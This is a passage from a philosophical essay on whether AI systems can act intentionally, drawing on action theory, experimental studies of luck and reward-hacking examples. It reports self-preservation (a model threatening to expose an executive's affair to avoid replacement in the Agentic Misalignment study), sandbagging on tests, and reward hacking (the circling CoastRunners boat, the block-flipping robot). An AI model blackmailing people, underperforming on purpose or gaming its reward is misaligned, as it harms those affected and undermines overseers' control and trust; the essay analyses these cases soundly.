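- several events taken together do predict it, as when a robot flips a block only if exactly one of two lamps is lit.

None of these is sufficient alone. For example, choosing an action by throwing a die makes it hard to predict, but not intentional. Pandžić and colleagues expect an agent that plans with a model of its environment to score high on memory, independence from single events and complexity, and a simple reflex agent to score low, but they have not yet tested this.

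A robot that flips the block every time would score poorly on the five measures. Its next action is certain, so there is no conflict between alternatives, and neither its past actions nor the environment adds information about what it will do. A robot that wavered between stacking and flipping could easily score higher, even if its desire for the high face were no stronger. The measures also apply to actions, not outcomes, so they can't be used to determine whether the robot intended to turn the block over or to scratch the table.

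### Representation, modelling and thermostats

An outcome can explain what a system does even if nothing in the system represents that outcome. *Model-free* reinforcement learning systems learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict what those actions lead to. A robot trained this way might flip any red block it sees. Training strengthened the habit because flipping left the block's bottom face high, but nothing in the robot may represent a high face. It might even flip a block whose bottom face was already high, and so fail the behavioural test.

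Ward and colleagues' main definition requires a model of the world because it concerns the agent's own view of its options and their effects. To justify inferring intentions from behaviour, they cite Richens and Everitt's result that a system that adapts almost optimally to many changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for this result to apply roughly, but concede that it is unclear how far language models really use such a model. People can also act intentionally out of habit. A commuter may follow a familiar route without thinking about it and still intend to get home, although they could say where they were going if asked.

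Cano Córdoba's method has no access to an agent's beliefs either. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads speed-limit signs, taking 30 for 80. It speeds up in every slow zone, so it appears to break the limit intentionally when it is trying to keep to it. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the flaw is "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. That may justify taking the car off the road, but it is a poor reason to say that the car intended to speed, since its mistake is what distinguishes it from a car that did.

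The answers also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, but if one variable covers both, they intend the death too. Likewise, in the block example, a modeller who used a single variable for "upside down, with a scratch" would find that the robot intended the scratch.

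Whether the robot counts as acting intentionally also depends on the alternative its method is compared with. If the alternative is waiting, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that the robot intentionally raises the face whenever flipping works, which is 90% of the time. If the alternative is stacking, guaranteeing the high face only where stacking would fail and flipping would work is enough to bring stacking up to 0.96. By the definition, the robot then intentionally raises the face in only 36% of attempts, even though it does the same thing for the same reason each time. In the other 54% in which it succeeds, stacking would have worked too, so its choice made no difference to the result.

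Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent", and say the same of causation and blame. They suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expected, or with what morality required. Such comparisons can fit ordinary speech. If everybody expected someone to take one job, and he takes another at the same salary to impress his girlfriend, he intends to impress her but perhaps not to earn the salary, which he would have earned anyway. They think a single variable for hitting and killing is right in the trolley case if the person at the lever cannot even imagine hitting someone without killing them. We can ask whether that is true of a human being, but for a robot we return to the question of what the system represents.

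Even a thermostat passes the behavioural test for intending a warm room. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and leaves it off if someone guarantees that the room will be warm. Its intention quotient for a warm room would also be high. But if someone holds a candle under its sensor, it leaves the heating off while the room stays cold, so perhaps it intends only a warm sensor. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to "a very broad range of systems". They reply that the ascription is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, which picks the best policy under every change to its environment. A thermostat does this only if the changes are confined to the temperature, since it will keep heating a room with the windows open.

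The thermostat would score low on Pandžić and colleagues' measures, since a single reading predicts everything it does. But the robot that always flips would also score low, even though it was supposed to be a clear case of a system using a method because the method serves its goal.

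## The view that AI systems have no intentions

If a thermostat can pass a test for intention, perhaps the test measures something else. People who hold that AI systems have no intentions can accept everything the tests show about how a system's behaviour depends on its results, but they deny that the system is committed to anything.

On this view, "the AI did it unintentionally" is as mistaken as "the AI did it on purpose". We can say that the person at the light switch alerted the burglar unintentionally only because they turned on the light intentionally. If a picture had fallen off the wall and hit the switch, it would also have alerted the burglar, but nobody would say that the picture did so unintentionally. "Nonintentionally" doesn't fit either, because it describes people like the sniper, who know what they are causing. So if AlphaGo has no intentions, none of these words describes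 how it played Move 37.

The designers' intentions are a separate matter, so people can still call the frozen grin unintended if they mean that the designers did not intend it.

### Baker and the first person

Baker (1981) gave an early argument for this view in *Why Computers Can't Act*. Baker argues that machines are not agents because an agent must be able to form intentions, and forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, which machines lack. The account of intention comes from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think and endorse thoughts such as "I shall do A".

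The "I" matters because no name or description can replace it. Baker imagines a multimillionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory after being kidnapped. He reads about the missing millionaire in the newspaper and comes to believe that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is rich. Similarly, someone who intends to go home must think of the person going home as "I", not just as someone who happens to be them.

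Baker thinks that no program could produce this perspective, because a program applies rules to information and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that's me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. When a computer prints "I", Baker thinks the word is only another name for the computer. Baker concludes that machines cannot lie, try to avoid mistakes or be malevolent.

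The Oedipus example shows that a person can know the facts without drawing the first-person conclusion. It doesn't show that a physical process can't reach that conclusion, since human brains somehow do. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, also objects that Baker treats every program like a toy car that follows the notches on a disk. Machines can gather information that no programmer gave them, and some programs evolve by mutation and selection, so strictly speaking they have no programmer.

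Berkich's main reply is that intention does not require Baker's first-person perspective. On Davidson's account, people act with an intention if a favourable attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way. It has to be a belief about themselves, that by doing one thing they will do another. But the distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* applies here too, so a system could believe, of itself, that its move will win without thinking "I shall win". It would only have to represent itself in some way, and a Go program already has to keep track of which stones are its own.

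Berkich adds that a caveman running from a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree". This objection is less persuasive, because Castañeda treats intending as a disposition, and having a disposition takes no time. Dogs are a harder case for Baker. Even in 1981, she allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense, although they can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. In later work that Berkich quotes, she describes a dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried one, reasoning from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker's 1981 argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI using a method intentionally in the sense that a dog can.

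Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose the destination, and the rovers mapped the obstacles, compared routes and picked one. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and concedes that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

### Consciousness is a separate question

Consciousness and intention can each occur without the other. A patient lying awake in pain is conscious but may intend nothing at that moment, and a writer who intends to finish an article by the end of the month still intends this during dreamless sleep. So a lack of feeling does not by itself show that machines cannot intend anything, though it is easy to draw that conclusion from Baker's argument.

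The example of the sleeping writer doesn't prove that something never conscious could have intentions, because the writer will wake up. But anyone who argues that AI systems have no intentions because they are not conscious also needs to show that intention depends on consciousness. Berkich thinks it would be foolish for a roboticist to claim that there is something it is like to be their robot, but argues that robots could form intentions. Baker grants, for the sake of argument, that machines have internal states with content, and denies only that they can think of those states as their own.

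### Purposes conferred by designers

Another argument is that people build machines for their own reasons, so perhaps any purpose a machine has is really theirs. Berkich describes sceptics who conclude that a machine's agency is only derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of *intentionality*, their word for being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does an intention to go there. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning but has not made a mistake.

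Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a coin detector from an American drinks machine. It is meant to accept US quarters, so accepting a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same size, weight and metal, is an error. If a company in Panama then selects the detector because it can recognise quarter-balboas, accepting one becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes the error, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

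If a machine's purposes come only from people in this way, a method can still serve the designers' purpose when none of them had it in mind. Move 37 is an easy case because DeepMind's team wanted the program to win and the move helped it win. The move therefore served their purpose even though none of them had thought of it.

The flipped Lego block is a harder case, because the designers wanted a stack and the flip did nothing to produce one. Still, the flip differs from malfunctions such as the thermometer's wrong temperature or a robot dropping the block, because training reinforced it for raising the block's bottom face.

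The designers wrote a reward for a high bottom face, but they never wanted one for its own sake. Perhaps the flip served the purpose written into that reward. But if a machine can get a purpose from designers who never had it themselves, tracing the purpose back to them does not show that it is theirs.

Dennett imagines a much more independent machine, a robot that someone builds to protect their capsule while they sleep until the year 2401. The sleeper cannot give it instructions, so it has to form subsidiary goals of its own, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett's opponents would still say that the robot only behaves as if it were deciding and planning. Dennett replies that people are in the same position, since natural selection built them as "survival machines" for their genes, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase. If purposes that come from a design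 process are not really one's own, then human purposes are not our own either.

An opponent could answer that human purposes must be original because natural selection has no purposes to pass on. But no designer intended to raise the bottom face either, so it is hard to see why the robot's purpose should count as borrowed. The parallel isn't exact, because designers choose a reward and nobody chose what natural selection would favour.

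### Designs that nobody intended

Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. Pumping blood is therefore their function and the rhythm is a side effect, although no mind ever drew that distinction. Dennett also describes a newly hatched cuckoo that tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which would leave it with no rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. The chick surely has no idea why it does this. The method suits its end very well, but neither the chick nor anyone else intended it.

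This undermines the argument that a machine's purposes must be its designers', because a method can have a function that does not come from anyone's intention. But it also gives sceptics a good way to describe the flipped block, which is to say that flipping has a function, just as a heart does, and that neither the designers nor the robot intended it.

A behaviour's function is different from an intention, even when the system learned the behaviour itself. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. If a habit's function is the effect that made training preserve it, then the function of running to the end was to collect coins, even though, by the behavioural test, the agent did not intend to collect them.

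### When learning gives a system goals

Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, a paper in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), tries to say when a system has goals of its own as well as parts with functions. On this account, a system is an agent with goals if it meets two conditions:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
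- That process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and it works to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, fails the second condition. In training, it received the correct label for each image, and its answer did not affect which image came next. A reinforcement learning system can meet both conditions because it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

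One common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

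Suppose a robot earns 1 point for turning a block over and nothing for gripping it, but has to grip the block before it can turn it. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by the full error. On the first attempt, the estimate for gripping stays at 0 and the estimate for turning rises to 1. On the second attempt, the error for gripping is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for gripping rises to 0.9. The robot now puts a high value on gripping because of what it leads to, even though gripping itself has never earned a point. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and considers it essential to agency.

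On Butlin's account, a program that only plans, using a model its programmers supplied, is not an agent because it does not learn. If the delivery company's program worked that way, it would have no goals, however ingenious the round it planned. A system that learned only to copy a reinforcement learner's outputs would have no goals either, because its own training was not sensitive to what those outputs lead to. Two robots could flip blocks in exactly the same way while only one of them had a goal. Butlin accepts this surprising result because he thinks agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions.

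If Butlin is right, a robot's training can give it a goal that none of its designers had. But he does not claim that this is what it means for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could have goals in his sense without having any commitments that guide its planning. His view would therefore answer the argument that machines have only the purposes people give them, without showing that machines have intentions.

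### Prediction as evidence

On Dennett's less demanding view, a system counts as having beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well and in many situations. He calls this treatment the *intentional stance*. Anyone who assumed that AlphaGo wanted to win, and knew how strong it was, could have predicted without looking at its code that it would find good moves, but they could not have predicted Move 37. The success of the stance is therefore better evidence that AlphaGo intended to win than that it had a specific intention about that move.

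*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) treats success in explaining a system's behavior by assuming it is an agent as evidence of agency, not as the definition of agency. Similarly, physicists explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is evidence that it does. The evidence for agency is especially strong when no explanation works without it. A thermostat lacks this stronger evidence because its sensor reading already explains what it does, without any desire for warmth.

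Keshet objects that the stance shows only how people model a system, and that beliefs people find it useful to ascribe may mean nothing to the system. List partly answers the related objection that an AI is just an algorithm by pointing out that a human being is also a collection of cells, yet we can still explain someone's vote by their preferences. This comparison shows that a mechanical description does not rule out intentions, but it does not show that any particular AI has them.

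Researchers disagree most about language models. List describes the worry that the models' answers vary too much with the prompt to reflect stable beliefs. Against this, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who argue that beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It adds that even if a model's words are about things in the world, the model need not be using them intentionally.

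Keshet argues that language models have no intentions, partly on the grounds that they lack commitments. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. That is a good reason to doubt that it has lasting commitments, but it might still settle on a plan within a single task and keep to it. Keshet also writes that models learn to predict the next word and that sampling, which is how they generate text, plays no part in training. This is true only of the first stage of training. When developers then use reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and the training process rewards some of them.

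### Reading intentions into blackmail

In *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026), Costa argues that safety researchers build intentions into their experiments and then claim to find them. Costa's main example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave language models the role of "Alex", an AI that monitors a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace Alex. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

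Lynch and colleagues had repeatedly revised their prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and had tried to imply that it was the only way to protect the model's goals. Costa therefore takes the 96% to measure how probable blackmail is as the continuation of a story full of betrayals. Blackmail was the most coherent way to continue that story, so Costa sees no need to suppose that anything in the model wanted to survive.

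The criticism is a good reason not to treat 96% as a measure of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, but it is a weaker argument against intention. A person still blackmails intentionally when someone else has set up the situation so that blackmail seems the only way out. The fact that the model produces one probable word after another is not a good argument against intention either, because it describes how the model works at a lower level, as a description of brain cells would for a person.

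Costa also draws on Nietzsche, who held that grammar misleads people into adding a doer to every deed. People say that lightning flashes, for example, as if the lightning were separate from the flash. But Nietzsche meant this to apply to humans too. If his argument shows that Alex had no intentions, it also shows that the people who designed the experiment had none, and then nobody can call the blackmail unintended.

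Costa is also troubled by a paper by Naik, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which describes models' goals as "unintended" but calls the problem "intent misalignment". Costa asks how a goal can be both unintended and a matter of intent. The two descriptions are consistent if the model intended the goal and the company deploying it did not, but the paper would still have to show that the model can intend anything.

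Costa's complaint about a report by Apollo Research and OpenAI (Schoen et al., 2025) is harder to answer. The report's abstract gives "intentionally underperforming" on tests as an example of a covert action, while the main text explains that the definition of covert action does not rely on the AI's intent. Both statements are about the AI's intentions, so it does not help to ask whose intention is meant. The researchers could have avoided the problem by omitting "intentionally", which their definition does not need.

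## When a goal reached by an unplanned route is reached intentionally

Designers may have achieved their goal intentionally even if they did not intend the method their system found. But people can also intend a result, act to get it, and get it without having brought it about intentionally.

Donald Davidson gave an example that he credited to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone to kill him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and caused his death, but did not kill him intentionally. This is causal deviance, in which someone reaches an intended result by a route that departs from their plan.

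The route can also go wrong between the intention and the movement. In another of Davidson's cases, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish to drop the man caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally.

Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that this is a problem for any theory that explains actions by goals, whether or not it treats goals as causes. In one of Barry's examples, Andy, a terrible basketball player, throws the ball wildly at the hoop. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that turns on a fan, and the fan blows the ball in. Andy threw the ball in order to score, but scored only by accident. The same could happen to an AI system that passes the tests of intention based on what it would do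 if an outcome were guaranteed. Those tests can show that the system acted for the sake of the outcome, but not that it reached the outcome intentionally.

### Why a more detailed plan does not help

One might say that the man planned for the bullet to kill the victim, and it didn't. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that people's intentions often leave the means open, so this answer has to add details to what the man intended. If he says he meant the bullet to hit the victim in the chest, we can imagine that it does, but that a bulletproof vest stops it and the impact knocks the victim onto a sharp knife. If he says he meant the bullet itself to kill, we can invent another accident. His plan soon contains more detail than anyone has in mind when they shoot.

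The objection applies especially to designers, whose plans are partial on purpose. A team that leaves the method to a search has no detailed plan, so if deviance were only a mismatch with such a plan, the team could never reach its goal by a deviant route.

Di Nucci thinks these people lack control, which a detailed plan cannot supply. Suppose Ian shoots Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and steers it. Everything goes as Ian planned, but Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen intentionally, or even that he killed her.

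### Mele and Moser's four conditions

In 1994, Mele and Moser published an analysis of intentional action that Shepherd still considers the most detailed available. In plain words, someone does something intentionally if and only if:

1. They do it, and their doing it is an action.
2. In doing it, they follow a plan that is part of their intention.
3. Either the way it comes about does not differ much from the way their evidence makes most likely, or their success shows a reliable skill at doing it in that way.
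4. Their route is a predictably reliable way of succeeding in their circumstances, and this depends on their having reliable control over whether they succeed.

The third condition excludes the man with the gun, because his evidence suggested a bullet wound and missing by a mile does not show skill. But the condition compares what happened with the person's evidence, so the plan does not have to describe the route in detail.

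Mele and Moser argue for including evidence with the example of Ann, who hands out admission slips at an orchestra hall. She keeps the blue slips, which are for men, in her left pocket and gives them out without looking. One evening, the slip she takes from that pocket for Harry is white litmus paper that turns blue when a human hand touches it. Ann wears gloves, so the paper stays white until Harry takes it. He ends up with a blue slip, as Ann intended. But her evidence indicated that the slip was already blue, and she has no skill at giving people slips that change colour. Mele and Moser therefore conclude that she did not intentionally give Harry a blue slip.

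### Control and a good plan

Shepherd agrees that evidence and skill matter, but thinks they matter because they affect control. Misleading evidence leads to bad plans, which fail more often. On Shepherd's simpler account, someone acts intentionally when they have enough control over their behaviour to make it match a good plan, and it matches because they exercise that control. Having control means being able to match behaviour to the plan repeatedly and flexibly in similar circumstances. A plan is good if following it in those circumstances reliably achieves its aim.

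Suppose LeBron James plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles. If he tells his driver the right airport and boards the right plane, he goes to Los Angeles intentionally. If he names the wrong airport and boards the wrong plane, and strong gusts blow it to Los Angeles, he does not go there intentionally. He reached the city he intended to reach, but what he did along the way did not match his plan.

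The account allows for very odd routes. Shepherd imagines a player whose shots all bounce several times on the rim before dropping in. If the shots keep going in, the bounces are not deviant, however strange they look, and the people watching may have the wrong expectations.

However, the answer depends on which circumstances count as similar. Ann's plan was to hand Harry whatever was in her left pocket. The plan never fails if we consider only evenings when the stray slip is litmus paper, but it sometimes fails if we include evenings when the slip is plain white paper. Shepherd's rule is to start from the actual situation, with everything in it that affects the result, and consider how it might have varied. We still have to judge how much to vary it.

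### A win by a move nobody expected

DeepMind's team planned to train a program, enter it in the match and place its stones for it. Their evidence indicated that the program would look ahead and choose strong moves, but it did not make any particular choice for move 37 likely. The program did both, so the win meets Mele and Moser's third condition, even though Move 37 surprised everyone. The plan was also reasonably reliable, since AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee. On both accounts the team won intentionally, although nobody on it had specifically intended Move 37.

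The AlphaGo team planned for the program to choose the moves, whereas Ian's plan did not include the superhero who takes over halfway and does the difficult work in Di Nucci's example. The team had also tested the program and could have withdrawn it, and relying on something one has built and tested is a way of controlling a result. These differences count against the objection that AlphaGo played the same part as the superhero.

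If AlphaGo can do anything intentionally, it also won intentionally, because its estimates favoured the move and it was reliably good at finding such moves.

### A high score without the task

In causal deviance, the intended result comes about, as it does when the pigs kill the victim. The designers of the block-stacking robot wanted a red block on a blue one and did not get it, so the flipped block is not a case of causal deviance relative to what they wanted.

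But the designers also specified a target, a high bottom face, and the robot reached it. It is harder to decide whether they achieved this target intentionally. Their evidence pointed to a high face produced by stacking, and the robot produced one by flipping, so they are in much the same position as Ann. They might still meet the third condition through skill, if they are reliably good at training robots to score well by whatever method works. Shepherd's account is easier to satisfy, because training was a good way to get a high score even though it was a bad way to get a stack. On that account, the designers could have intentionally produced a robot that scores well while failing to produce one that stacks.

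The robot flips the block because flipping raises the bottom face, it has learned to do this reliably, and nothing intervenes between its choice and the result. If a robot can do anything intentionally, it raised the bottom face intentionally. Training never gave it the aim of stacking the blocks, so it did not try to stack them and fail.

### A fluke in the simulator

Suppose instead that a half-trained robot in a simulation drops the red block, and for an instant the block overlaps the table. The simulator does not allow solid objects to overlap, so it pushes them apart with enough force to throw the red block onto the blue one. The designers get the stack they wanted, but on both accounts neither they nor the robot brought it about intentionally. The designers had no reason to expect this route, the robot had no skill at it, and it would almost never work again.

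Suppose training reinforces what the robot did just before the fluke, until it can drop the block at the angle needed to stack it and succeeds nine times out of ten. The route is as strange as before, but on Shepherd's account the robot now stacks the blocks intentionally, if it can do anything intentionally. There is also a good case that the designers acted intentionally, since they planned to keep searching until the simulated robot could stack reliably, and the search succeeded. On Mele and Moser's account, that case is weaker if the designers' evidence gave them strong reason to expect an ordinary grasp, and it may then depend on their skill at running searches.

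But if the designers wanted a robot for a real workshop, where tables do not throw blocks into the air, the same plan was a poor one. They intentionally obtained a stack in the simulator, but they have not obtained a robot that can stack real blocks.

### Where the accounts disagree

Mele and Moser discuss Mike, who will win $20 on his next throw of two fair dice unless he throws a double six. He wants to win, so he throws, and gets a seven. His chance of winning was 35/36, or about 97%. According to Mele and Moser, he did not intentionally throw something other than a double six, because he had no control over which faces landed up, and they call his success statistically reliable luck.

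Shepherd disagrees, while admitting that this is counterintuitive. His example is Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash sometimes misses through carelessness, but sometimes he misses despite doing everything he can. If he still scores intentionally when the ball goes in, then we can demand no more than reliability, and Mike is reliable too. Shepherd also cites Joshua Gert's argument against requiring agents to be able to improve their odds. Someone who sets off a device with a 92% chance of killing another person, and who cannot improve those odds, plainly kills intentionally if it works.

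Chance also affects how AI systems learn. Suppose 35 out of 36 training runs produce a robot that can stack objects, and a team gets one on its first run. Shepherd would count this success as intentional, but Mele and Moser would first ask whether the team controlled the outcome.

Usually it did, because a team can test the robot and run the training again. Mike had only one throw. Imagine another player who wants a six and may throw a die up to 30 times, stopping at the first six. The chance of a six on any one throw is only 1/6, but the chance of getting at least one is:

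1 − (5/6)³⁰ ≈ 0.996

This player cannot control any single throw but can choose which one to stop at. That seems enough to get a six intentionally, even by Mele and Moser's standards.

A search can make an unlikely success reliable. If one random candidate in a thousand works, a program that tests 10,000 independent candidates and keeps one that works will succeed with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. Nobody could have predicted which candidate it would keep, but it was no accident that the candidate worked, so a success can be both unforeseen and intentional. However, the search is reliable only at finding what it tests for. If it tests whether a block's bottom face is high, running it for longer makes a high face more likely but doesn't necessarily make a stack more likely.

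### How people judge lucky successes

Experiments on ordinary speakers support the idea that luck counts against acting intentionally. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, gave each participant a story about someone who achieves their goal. In the lucky version of one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He thinks that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact, Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the other version, Alvin correctly believes that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

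In three further stories, luck enters differently:

- An employee who hates cruises picks a number in a lottery and, as hoped, does not win a cruise. In the other version he knows that his boss has rigged the draw.
- A desert guide leads a group towards a mirage and happens to find water there.
- A spy has to send a signal at exactly 4pm and relies on a clock that stopped at 4pm the day before.

Participants rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings, with the ordinary version of each story before the lucky one.

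| Story | Participants | "Did it intentionally" | "Knows how to do it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 43.1 / −9.8 | 40.0 / 3.8 |
| Lottery | 157 | 43.7 / 2.1 | 39.0 / −6.7 |
| Water | 159 | 28.3 / −10.8 | 18.1 / −19.4 |
| Clock | 158 | 46.4 / 11.5 | 46.5 / 31.3 |

Pavese and colleagues conclude that acting intentionally depends partly on knowing how to do the thing. They argue that deviance alone does not explain the results, because nothing interferes with the lottery, and that a mismatch with the plan does not explain them either, because the guide goes north to find water and finds it there. The lottery result fits poorly with Shepherd's account. Avoiding a win in a draw with a million numbers is far more reliable than Mike's throw, yet participants were close to neutral about whether the employee lost intentionally.

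Knowing how to reach an end does not require knowing how to bring about every step. In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese and Henne studied cases like that of Jane, a game-show contestant who pushes a button that opens one of ten doors at random. She knows there is a car behind door three, and door three opens. Across four such stories, 843 people disagreed on average that the person achieved the end intentionally (an average rating of −11), and disagreed more strongly that the person brought about the means intentionally (−28). Ratings of whether the person knew how to bring about the end and the means showed a similar gap.

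When another group read that the button always opened door three and that Jane knew this, the gap disappeared, and both ratings rose to about 44. When the button always opened door three but Jane did not know it, the ratings fell to −8 for winning the car and −20 for opening the door. A reliable route was therefore not enough for high ratings if Jane did not know it was reliable. In a larger experiment that varied Jane's knowledge, however, the gap between the two intentionality ratings did not change as predicted.

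If people judge designers in the same way, they should be more willing to say that DeepMind's team won intentionally than that it played Move 37 intentionally, because the team knew how to produce a program that won at Go but not how to find that move.

In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien instead proposes that people judge whether a result was intentional by how strongly the person's desire for it caused it. In one experiment, 142 people read about a girl who wants a green gumball, presses the button marked "G" and gets one. She either knows what the button does or picks it at random. The machine either works properly, drawing from a mostly green container, or draws from a mostly purple one by mistake. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how intentionally she got the green gumball at 4.65 on average when the machine worked and 3.14 when it made a mistake, although the mistake did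 not affect what she knew or wanted. The mistake made more difference when she knew what the button did. Ratings of whether she got the gumball because she wanted it followed the same pattern.

The girl could not know which gumball the machine would dispense. To reach her goal intentionally, she only needed to know what the button did and to have a machine that worked. Designers who use a well-tested search are in a similar position.

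### When the result is good or bad

Moral judgments complicate this. The philosopher Ronald Butler pointed out that nobody says a dice player rolled a six intentionally, but that someone who puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires a fatal shot kills the victim intentionally, even though the odds are the same. Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, argues that moral considerations affect such judgments. Participants in Nadelhoffer (2005), *Skill, luck, control, and intentional action*, read about someone who prevents a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a ten-digit password. They judged that this person prevented the explosion intentionally, despite odds of one in ten billion. Cova and colleagues successfully replicated this study in 2018.

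This judgment is hard to reconcile with Mele and Moser's account or with Shepherd's, because a random guess involves no relevant skill and is a hopeless plan. Quillien also finds it hard to explain. The judgment may show that control is not essential to the ordinary idea of acting intentionally, as Nadelhoffer concludes, or that people's approval of a result influences how they describe the way it came about.

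Quillien compared the effects of skill and morality by asking 198 people about a marksman who hits a bull's-eye or shoots his aunt dead. In some versions he is an expert, and in others his hand slips and the shot goes wild but still hits. His skill made much less difference to how intentional people rated the act when he killed his aunt. In *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015) likewise studied flukes, such as a gunman's hand slipping and the bullet ricocheting off a rock into the target. People called these successes more intentional when the outcome was immoral.

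Deviance still affects how responsible people think someone is. *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom, 2003) reports four studies in which people gave less blame or praise when an intention led to its result in an unusual way. The fourth study suggested that this comes from gut feeling, not deliberation. This is consistent with the finding of Sousa and colleagues, who compared immoral successes with morally neutral ones. A killer whose bullet ricochets can seem to act more intentionally than a target shooter whose bullet does the same, and still be blamed less than a killer whose bullet flies straight.

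## What AI systems show about where a method comes from

The stories about marksmen and lottery players state what each person wanted and knew. With a real AI system, people have to infer these things from how it arrived at its method. One of the best clues is when the search for that method took place.

If the search for a method took place during training, all the comparing of methods may have happened then, leaving the system with only a habit. There is a stronger case that a system chose a method as a means to its goal if it compared methods while running. Some systems also write out their reasoning as they work, which can show whether they knew their users would object.

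### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and beat the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could travel in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

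The designers did not intend this method, even in general terms. They had included the game in a benchmark to measure how well learning systems race, and a boat that never finishes the race is of little use for measuring that.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the failure by the kind of reward the targets provided. Designers often add a *shaping reward* for steps on the way to a goal, but this can change which policy is best unless the reward is "potential-based". In the simplest version, this means giving each position a value, Φ, and rewarding the agent for the change in value:

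reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If Φ is the distance along the course in metres, a boat earns 50 points for advancing 50 metres and loses them if it drifts back, so a lap that ends where it began earns nothing. In CoastRunners, however, the boat earned more points with every lap of the lagoon.

This explains why training favoured circling, but not whether the agent circled for the sake of the points. Reward can fix a habit in a system that represents nothing about its goal. Imagine a much simpler boat that makes only one decision, whether to turn left into the lagoon or right towards the finish. A single number, θ, sets the probability p that it turns left:

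p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

θ starts at 0, so the boat is equally likely to turn either way. Turning left earns 12 points and turning right earns 10. After each attempt, the training process makes the turn the boat has just taken more likely, and it makes a bigger adjustment when the turn earned more:

- After a left turn, θ changes by 0.01 × 12 × (1 − p).
- After a right turn, θ changes by −0.01 × 10 × p.

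At the start, a left turn raises θ by 0.06 and a right turn lowers it by 0.05. The average change is 0.02 × p × (1 − p), which is always positive, so after several thousand attempts the boat turns left almost every time. The boat keeps only one number from its training, and nothing in it represents points, targets or a race. An engineer would still mention the extra points to explain why the boat turns left.

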